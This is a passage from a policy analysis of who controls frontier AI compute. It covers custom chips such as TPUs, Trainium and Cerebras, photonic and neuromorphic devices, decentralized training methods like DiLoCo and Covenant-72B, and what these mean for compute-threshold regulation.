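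This was a fairly easy change for Google, though, because it built on what the company already knew. A TPU is a digital chip that does the same arithmetic as a GPU, comes from the same factories and needs the same power and cooling.

The other hyperscalers still rely mostly on Nvidia. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft have their own AI chips but produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. Meta plans to mass-deploy its most advanced chip, the MTIA 500, in late 2027, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

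#### Who uses them

Anthropic is the most important outside user of TPUs. It said in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) that it would use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Anthropic (2026) then announced an agreement for several more gigawatts, starting in 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta signed a multibillion-dollar TPU deal in February 2026, the same month it agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's next GPUs.

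Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in October 2026 that the business had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including AI labs and financial institutions (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Until recently, customers could use TPUs only in Google's cloud, but Google now also installs them in customers' own data centers.

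Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, has fewer large users. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article, says that 1.4 million Trainium chips are deployed and that Anthropic's models run on more than a million of them. Anthropic alone therefore uses over 70 percent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at the end of 2025.

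Amazon is also paying to keep Anthropic as a customer. It agreed to invest $5 billion in the company and up to $20 billion more later, while Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to Amazon. OpenAI has a deal for 2 gigawatts. Amazon reported in 2026 that it had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium, and that customers had reserved much of Trainium4 about 18 months before its broad release.

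Long contracts make it hard for customers to leave. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Some of that money probably pays for Nvidia GPUs, which both clouds also rent out. But a startup with a better chip in 2028 would be competing for whatever Anthropic had left to spend.

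#### Why smaller customers stay with Nvidia

Smaller clouds see little demand for TPUs. An executive at the neocloud Nebius told The Information that 99 percent of the demand the company sees is for Nvidia's GPUs, and that the few customers who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees. An executive at CoreWeave pointed out that the leading TPU users, Google, Anthropic and Meta, are also among the largest buyers of GPUs.

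The cost of adapting software would explain this pattern. Amazon says Trainium2 offers about 30 percent better price-performance than comparable GPUs, so the same work should cost about 23 percent less. If a customer needs 50 engineers at $500,000 a year each to adapt and maintain its software, switching saves money only if the customer spends more than about $108 million a year on compute. Most startups spend far less than that, while Anthropic spends hundreds of times as much.

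New hardware therefore tends to help the largest users first. Their advantage shrinks if the software problem becomes easier. According to daily.dev, developers who use PyTorch, a popular programming framework for AI, can move a model to Trainium3 by changing one line of code. If the switch took only two engineers, it would save money for anyone who spent more than about $4 million a year.

#### Selling the chips to other operators

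Google has started to sell TPUs and Amazon plans to sell its Trainium chips, though both companies could keep their chips to themselves. Chen (2026) reports in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first raised the possibility in the summer of 2026. By October, Jassy was saying that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027, according to 鲍 in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

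A company that sells a chip gets its money sooner, but it can earn more over five or six years by renting the chip out through its cloud, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). Selling makes the most sense when an operator can obtain more chips than it can house or pay for. If that is why operators sell, they could stop once power and capital become easier to find.

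The sales have already created a new operator. In May 2026, Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced a venture that would start with $5 billion and 500 megawatts of TPUs (Campbell, *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*). The company, Crux AI, launched in September. By the end of November, it was asking banks to raise its loan from $22 billion to as much as $29 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*). If its TPUs are as efficient as those Anthropic is leasing, 500 megawatts would power about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceX owned at the end of 2025.

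Crux shows that a large operator can have a reason to help others enter. However, Google's parent is one of its two backers, and Meta is close to leasing three-quarters of Crux's planned 2027 capacity for five years (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*). A regulator would have one more company to inspect, but would already know its chip supplier and main customer.

### Cerebras and Groq

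Independent designers are a better test of Teece's theory because they start without sites or customers. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Data can move between the chip's processors without leaving the silicon, which makes the chip very fast at inference.

Cerebras had revenue of $510 million in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that two customers supplied 86 percent of it. According to Claw Times, 62 percent came from a state-backed AI university in Abu Dhabi and 24 percent from G42, a company also based there. Investors questioned the relationship with G42 when Cerebras first applied to sell shares to the public in 2024, and a US government committee reviewed G42's stake in Cerebras on national security grounds. Cerebras withdrew the application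 in October 2025.

Cerebras went public in May 2026. Futuriom's *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (2026) describes the listing as the largest by a semiconductor company in the United States. By then it had much bigger customers. OpenAI had agreed to pay more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of inference capacity, with an option to expand to 2 gigawatts. Amazon had agreed to offer Cerebras systems through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and to buy about $270 million of Cerebras stock.

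Cerebras kept its independence, but it grew by supplying a frontier developer and a hyperscaler. Its OpenAI contract alone covers 40 percent as much power as all of OpenAI's data centers had at the end of 2025. If Cerebras runs that capacity itself, it will have become a large operator by using a new kind of chip, which premise 3 suggests should be difficult. It would also depend on OpenAI for most of its business.

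Groq designed chips for inference that keep a model in fast memory on the chip. Its first chip held only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, needed more than 300 of them. Groq rented out the chips through its own cloud service, GroqCloud.

In December 2025 Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia, and its founder, its president and other employees joined Nvidia, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Groq remained a separate company and kept its cloud service. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* values the deal at $20 billion and reports that Nvidia presented the first resulting chip three months later. Samsung makes the chip, which works alongside Nvidia's GPUs in the new Rubin systems, according to 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20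 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera*.

The license is non-exclusive, so another company could in principle obtain the same designs, but it would not get the engineers or their unwritten knowledge. Nvidia, which captured Groq's invention, is a chip vendor rather than an operator, and it will sell the new chip to much the same buyers as its GPUs. Groq's technology may now spread faster than it would have under Groq, but Groq itself has probably become less likely to grow into a large operator.

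### Photonic, analog, neuromorphic and quantum devices

TPUs, Cerebras's wafers and Groq's chips all do digital arithmetic. Four other kinds of device depart further from the GPU.

Photonic processors multiply matrices, the most common operation in AI, by splitting and recombining beams of light. The light needs little energy, but converting signals between light and electricity takes much more. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), from the company Lightmatter, describes a processor that ran standard image and language models. The processor performed about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt. An H100's peak is about 1.4 trillion per watt, so it was not yet more efficient than an H100.

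Lightmatter's first commercial products instead use light to carry data between ordinary chips. The company's investors include Google's venture capital arm. Better links let an operator join more chips into one system, so the first photonic products are likely to make large sites more useful.

Analog chips store each of a model's numbers as a physical property, such as a memory cell's conductance (how easily it conducts electricity). Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The chip can thus multiply and add without moving the stored numbers. Small errors in the currents limit precision, and rewriting the cells can be slow, so these chips suit inference better than training.

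Analog chips also need enough cells to hold the whole model. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), IBM researchers spread a model with 45 million parameters over five chips. At that density, a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 44,000 chips. Other designs are denser, but the first products are for much smaller models. In 2025 the startup EnCharge AI, which has received funding from venture investors and the US defense research agency DARPA, introduced an analog chip for laptops and workstations.

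Some neuromorphic chips compute only when a signal arrives, while others imitate the brain mainly by placing memory beside the processors. The best-known research chips are IBM's NorthPole and Intel's Loihi 2. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* calls the neuromorphic supply chain juvenile. Production runs are small, design costs are high, and researchers have trouble scaling the chips up and using them with ordinary software tools.

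Quantum computers use the physics of very small systems to solve certain problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers, in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. In 2024 Google showed with its 105-qubit Willow chip that adding qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, can reduce errors. IBM aims to build a large error-corrected machine by 2029. Quantum computers are poorly suited to training language models because they are slow to load ordinary data, and training uses trillions of words of it. Many designs need their chips cooled to near absolute zero, so customers usually use them through the cloud. Amazon and Microsoft already rent out other companies' quantum computers, so they have a place in this market even if their own machines fail.

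| Device | Stage | What it does well | Large site? | Main funders | How customers reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Links on sale; processors in early use | Moving data, multiplying matrices | Links make large sites more useful | Venture investors, including Google's | Parts for servers and chip packages |
| Analog | First products for PCs | Running small models on little power | No, but large models need many chips | Venture investors, DARPA, IBM | Cards and chips inside devices |
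| Neuromorphic | Mostly research chips | Reacting to occasional signals from sensors | No | IBM, Intel, public research money | Inside devices, research partnerships |
| Quantum | Small machines with frequent errors | Simulating molecules, factoring | Special cooling, but not gigawatts of power | Governments, large technology companies, venture investors | Mostly the cloud |

Large operators are well placed in photonics and quantum computing. Analog and neuromorphic chips fit Christensen's pattern better, because their first customers are makers of laptops, cars and medical devices.

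### AI that never touches a cloud

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* makes the strongest argument that a new device could escape compute governance altogether. Neuromorphic chips suit devices that must react quickly on little power, such as portable health monitors and self-driving cars. Such a device may have no connection to a data center, so there is no operator to question. Thresholds based on operation counts would not cover it either. The device may also keep learning after it is sold, so a safety test done beforehand might not describe how it behaves a year later.

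The paper supports this with two measurements. In one, 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters and produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100. But the cards were serving 28 requests at once, and the H100 only one. A GPU spends much of its time fetching the model from memory, and it can use each fetch for many requests. If the H100 had also served 28 requests at once, without slowing any of them or drawing more power, NorthPole's advantage would have fallen to 2.6 times. The NorthPole cards also used less precise numbers.

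NorthPole also doesn't make large models easier to hide. A model with 400 billion parameters is about 133 times as large, so at the same ratio it would need 133 of these 16-card servers, and their cards would draw about 90 kilowatts. The same model, at the same precision, would fit in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. NorthPole also performs ordinary digital arithmetic on an ordinary model, so a regulator could count its operations in the usual way.

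The measurement for Loihi 2, which computes only when signals arrive, fits the argument better. The chip used about 0.0025 millijoules to recognize a handwritten digit, while GPUs used 10 to 30 millijoules, or 4,000 to 12,000 times as much. However, digit recognition is a tiny task that leaves most of a GPU idle, so the ratio is weak evidence of how the chips would compare on a language model.

A developer can also train a model on GPUs and then copy it to small devices, but the training run would still need a large data center and fall under the thresholds. Compute governance would lose this control only if neuromorphic chips became a cheap way to *train* highly capable models. Researchers have trained networks on Loihi 2, but for simple tasks like recognizing digits. If that method worked for frontier models, a developer could train one without reaching the operation thresholds or needing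 a large data center. That would be far worse for regulators than having a few more operators.

For devices that learn after they are sold, the paper proposes other measurements. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever they change one of their connections. A device could then report

weight-change ratio = connections changed in a period ÷ all connections.

If a chip with a million connections normally changes 1,000 of them in an hour, its ratio of changed to total connections is 0.1 percent. A jump to 20 percent could mean that the chip is learning something new or that someone has tampered with it, but the ratio doesn't show what the chip learned. Someone also has to collect reports of the ratio, probably the manufacturer, so a government would regulate these devices as it regulates cars and pacemakers, and would care how many companies make them.

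### Signs of capture and signs of entry

Large operators are most likely to capture a new device when customers need thousands of units working together. Frontier developers get TPUs, Trainium and Cerebras's systems at this scale, in contracts for hundreds of megawatts or more. A designer without data centers then has to find a partner that has them or borrow heavily to build its own. Capture is also more likely when a device requires expensive software work, which only the largest users can justify, or when factory capacity is scarce, because large buyers can reserve it years ahead.

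Other operators are more likely to enter if a single unit of the new hardware is useful alone, existing software runs on it with little work, and many factories can make it. The analog chips for laptops meet the first condition, and perhaps will meet the others in time. They could bring in millions of new owners, as the microprocessor did, but those owners would not have frontier compute unless somebody could combine their machines.

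Strong patents or rare expertise seem to affect who makes money more than how many operators there are. Cerebras had technology that others could not easily copy, which helped it stay independent and win good contracts, but its customers were still large companies. The newness of the physics is also a poor predictor of whether today's large operators would capture a device. Quantum computers are the least like GPUs of all these devices, and cloud companies already rent them out.

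Some devices would have features from both groups. For example, dozens of older factories might be able to make a photonic processor that is useful only when thousands are used together. Hyperscalers would then lose the advantage of early access to chips but keep their advantage in sites and power. Companies with a large grid connection but no place in TSMC's queue, such as former Bitcoin miners and neoclouds, could compete, so the most likely result would be dozens of medium-sized operators.

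## Ways frontier compute could spread out

Frontier compute could also spread out without a new kind of chip. Many owners could pool ordinary GPUs to train a model together, or training could become cheap enough for far more companies to afford. People can also download powerful models and run them on their own machines, though this spreads the use of AI more than its development.

Writers use "decentralized training" both for one company training a model across several of its own data centers (multi-site training) and for many independent owners training a model together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses the term only for the second. Multi-site training could make very large sites unnecessary, but only training across many owners could make large operators unnecessary and so threaten premise 1, that few operators control frontier compute.

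### One company, many sites

Large companies already train across several sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and in 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The main reason to spread out is access to power. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more, so a company may get power sooner by requesting less at each of several sites.

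Epoch AI worked out how one company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites, each near an American gas plant with spare capacity. Every site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of data. It would use that data to calculate a gradient, which is a list of suggested adjustments, one for each parameter. The sites would then exchange their gradients over 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber and average them before starting the next batch. Each batch would take about 5 seconds and each exchange about 0.2 seconds, so the run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site.

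The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings. Real networks may cost more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes an industry analyst who says Microsoft has signed deals worth over $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. That is still small compared with what the hyperscalers spend on the data centers.

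A regulator would have little trouble overseeing such a run, because one company would own all 23 sites and each would be large. The smallest would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 275,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110.

Epoch AI expects companies to keep building single large campuses where they can get the power. Long-distance links can fail, construction across several states needs many permits, and future training methods might need more communication than the links can carry.

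Google has since shown that sites can work together over much slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which each group of chips trains at its own pace and a central synchronizer combines the results. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, according to Douillard (2026) in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly provide. Epoch AI's plan needed 6 million gigabits per second, but for a model 6,000 times as large. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training.

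The same system can use two generations of TPUs in one run, so Google can get more use out of its old and idle chips. The technique could help small owners pool their compute, but it is also helping Google, the largest owner, use more of its own.

### How to train with less communication

Independent owners have to make do with the internet. If they exchanged full gradients after every batch,

time per exchange = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ connection speed.

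Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. With 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange of data would take about 8 days. The model needed around 235,000 updates, each requiring an exchange, so training would take about 5,000 years.

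One solution is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant takes many training steps alone on its own share of the data. The participants then average their changes and continue from the same updated model. They can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Participants can also send less data in each exchange by transmitting only the biggest changes, rounded to a few bits. They keep a record of what they left out and add it to later exchanges.

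Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined both methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Participants took 30 steps between exchanges. Out of every 4,096 values, they sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter.

This is 146 times less than the usual 32 bits. Because participants also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less overall. They computed for 20 minutes at a time and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so their chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

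When participants work alone for longer, their copies of the model drift further apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one, which would be expensive but not impossible.

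Each participant in Covenant-72B also had to hold the whole model, which required a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so few hobbyists could join. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) avoided this requirement in *Agora* by dividing a model into seven stages and giving each participant only one. They trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. With the same computing power, the system processed 63 percent as much text as a cluster of H100s would have.

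Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores, is easier to spread out because machines can make the attempts separately. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, but it started from a 32-billion-parameter model that somebody else had trained.

### A thousandfold gap

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The table compares some of those runs with runs from 2026. Most of the totals are estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token.

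| Model | Compute from | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 servers of selected participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | Selected participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | At least 70 participants | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B, trained with Agora (July 2026) | 330 contributors' machines, plus some of the organizer's | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
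| Marin (started by September 2026) | One donor | 23 billion in use at a time, out of 535 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |

Covenant-72B used about one-thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, which was already eight months old. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. At most 20 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at any one time, with about 160 chips among them. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says modern frontier models use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

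According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralized training runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

But the trends probably can't last that long. Covenant-72B used an average of about 340 H100-equivalents. If decentralized runs took the same time but their compute grew 20-fold a year for five years, one run would need about a billion H100-equivalents. That would be nearly half the world's AI compute, even if the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Growth already seems to have slowed, since Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience.

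Epoch AI thinks developers can probably solve the communication problem even for frontier models. Getting enough machines is harder. Epoch looks at two earlier networks to estimate how many machines a decentralized project might attract.

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it had 280,000 GPUs and could perform 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as it took to train GPT-4. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns against applying the figure directly to AI, because simulating proteins is very different work. Many of the volunteers' GPUs would also have been too small or too poorly connected to train a large model.

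Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data center, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which is still at the frontier. This comparison is more encouraging for decentralized AI, but miners are paid in bitcoin. A decentralized AI project would have to rely on goodwill or pay owners of spare chips about as much as they could earn by renting them to a cloud company or developer, and rental prices rose in 2026. Even good pay might not attract many small owners, since about 50 miners ended up with half of Bitcoin's capacity. The $30 billion is also only 4 percent of what the five hyperscalers were expected to invest in 2026.

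From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000. It thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But at its figure of 20-fold growth a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized projects to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Marin's developers publish their code, experiments and training logs as they go, but the project's compute is no more dispersed than a company's. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the compute was a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. That gift should provide about five times as much computation as all of Covenant-72B's participants did together, which shows how much easier it is to get compute from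 one rich source.

Decentralized runs still have organizers. In Agora, a service run by Pluralis controls which machines may join, checks their software and assigns them work. In Covenant-72B, software called a validator scored each participant's contribution and chose which ones to include. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says that no project had become fully decentralized by 2025, though some had that goal. A government could therefore regulate the organizer, even if it couldn't track every machine's owner.

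Organizers can also be a weakness for the projects themselves. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the blockchain network that had hosted the training run over a governance dispute, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. Those who stayed planned a trillion-parameter run for May, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). In September, Open Athena called Marin, with about half as many parameters, the largest open and live training run in history. If that was correct, the trillion-parameter run had not gone ahead as planned.

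### When the same capability gets cheaper

Developers don't have to pool their compute if they need less of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect). But each developer can do more with the same budget (the performance effect), so those who spend the most can stay ahead.

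In simplified form,

effective compute = spending × efficiency.

Suppose training a model to today's best level costs $1 billion, and efficiency improves fourfold a year (an invented figure). After three years, the same level would cost about $16 million, which thousands of companies could afford. But a developer that still spent $1 billion would have 64 times as much effective compute as before. The ratio between two developers' effective compute would depend only on how much each spends. A developer that always spent $10 million, a hundredth of the leader's spending, would reach the leader's present level after about 3.3 years (log 100 ÷ log 4).

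In practice, some developers have caught up faster than this. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in July 2025. Six months later Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 86 times fewer than Grok 4.

Grok 4 may make progress look faster than it was, because it probably used an unusual amount of compute for its score. GPT-5 scored 150 a month after Grok 4 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, only 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are both speculative. Later developers can also learn from what the leaders publish and from the answers their models give, so efficiency doesn't improve at the same rate for everyone, although the simple formula assumes it does.

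By September 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the same index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It scored 18 points above Kimi K2.5, compared with a gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. There is therefore evidence for both effects, since a company with modest resources matched a recent frontier model while the companies with the most compute still had the best models.

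Kimi K2.5 is a problem for rules that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. Its estimated training compute is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a seventeenth of California's threshold. At the speeds assumed earlier, around 2,200 H100s could do the same amount of computation in 90 days.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* predicted this problem in 2024. A government can raise its threshold so that cheaper compute doesn't bring more small companies under the rule, but the rule then misses newer models that are as capable as those it was written for. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have added a minimum training cost of $100 million to its compute test. A cost test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a cheap model that can do what an expensive one did two years earlier. A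 government worried about a particular capability would have to test for it directly, whoever owned the chips.

### Open weights and small machines

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one. They can download an open-weight model instead.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models* estimates the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag.

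Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI safety institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Open models' cyber skills are already dangerous. Epoch AI reports that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

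Smaller models can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that performed as well as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks.

The largest open models don't fit on one gaming card. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 30 billion parameters at one byte each, so Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, needs at least 13 cards. In BigScience's *Petals*, volunteers run a model together over the internet, with each machine holding part of it. Petals produces up to 6 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, which is fast enough for one person to chat with but far too slow for a company with thousands of users.

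Running a model is also getting cheaper for those who rent. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

The release of open models doesn't mean that more organizations can train frontier models. Most of the leading open models on Epoch AI's list come from a few Chinese companies that each have a lot of compute, such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If these companies stopped publishing their models' parameters, open models would soon fall further behind the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that decentralized training would then matter more, because it would be one of the few remaining ways to get a new open model.

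Open weights reduce what governments can achieve by regulating large operators, since no operator can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But running many copies of a large model at once still takes a lot of specialized chips, usually in a data center. Governments therefore keep some control over large-scale use, but very little over someone running a model on one computer.

### Is there still time for policy?

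*Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists several ways new training methods could make oversight harder. Regulators may find it harder to detect large training runs or to see how much compute a developer uses in total across several providers. If a network has no one in charge, it may also be impossible for anyone to shut down a dangerous model. The paper also describes benefits. Decentralized training could keep a few companies from gaining too much power, and could use private data, such as recordings from cars, without its owners having to hand it over.

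Heim and Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated. They say that only around a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even when each company's compute is added up across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases and use cloud providers' records of large customers, which the providers could share through a government program.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Heim and Pilz mainly describe multi-site training by large companies, and their argument is convincing for that case because splitting a run among twenty buildings doesn't change who owns them. The paper's most serious concern is a future network with many owners and no organizer. It agrees that the hyperscalers will probably keep the lead, and the runs of 2026 are consistent with that.

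Transformer's article says that linking many small sites would require huge amounts of new fiber, which would be easy to notice. Google's 2026 experiment weakens that argument because it used links that data centers can often get already. The experiment involved a fairly small model, so it doesn't show that a frontier run could use such links, but regulators shouldn't count on construction work to reveal a run spread across many sites. Ownership records and cloud companies' own data are more dependable.

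Reinforcement learning is the biggest uncertainty. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that it is not well understood. If most of a frontier model's compute went into separate attempts at problems, a developer could spread that work across many small sites. But someone would still have to pay for the chips, and the developer would need a capable model to start from.

Epoch AI points out that rules that rely on large data centers can't reliably cover models small enough for decentralized networks to train. At present, those are models with 2023-level abilities, which anyone can already download. The networks will be able to train more capable models as they grow and as training becomes more efficient, even if the frontier stays far ahead.

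For now, open-weight models are a more urgent concern than decentralized training. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend that governments learn about new capabilities from the largest developers, who usually reach them first, and use the time before others catch up to prepare defenses. By the estimates above, governments would have between four and ten months, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.
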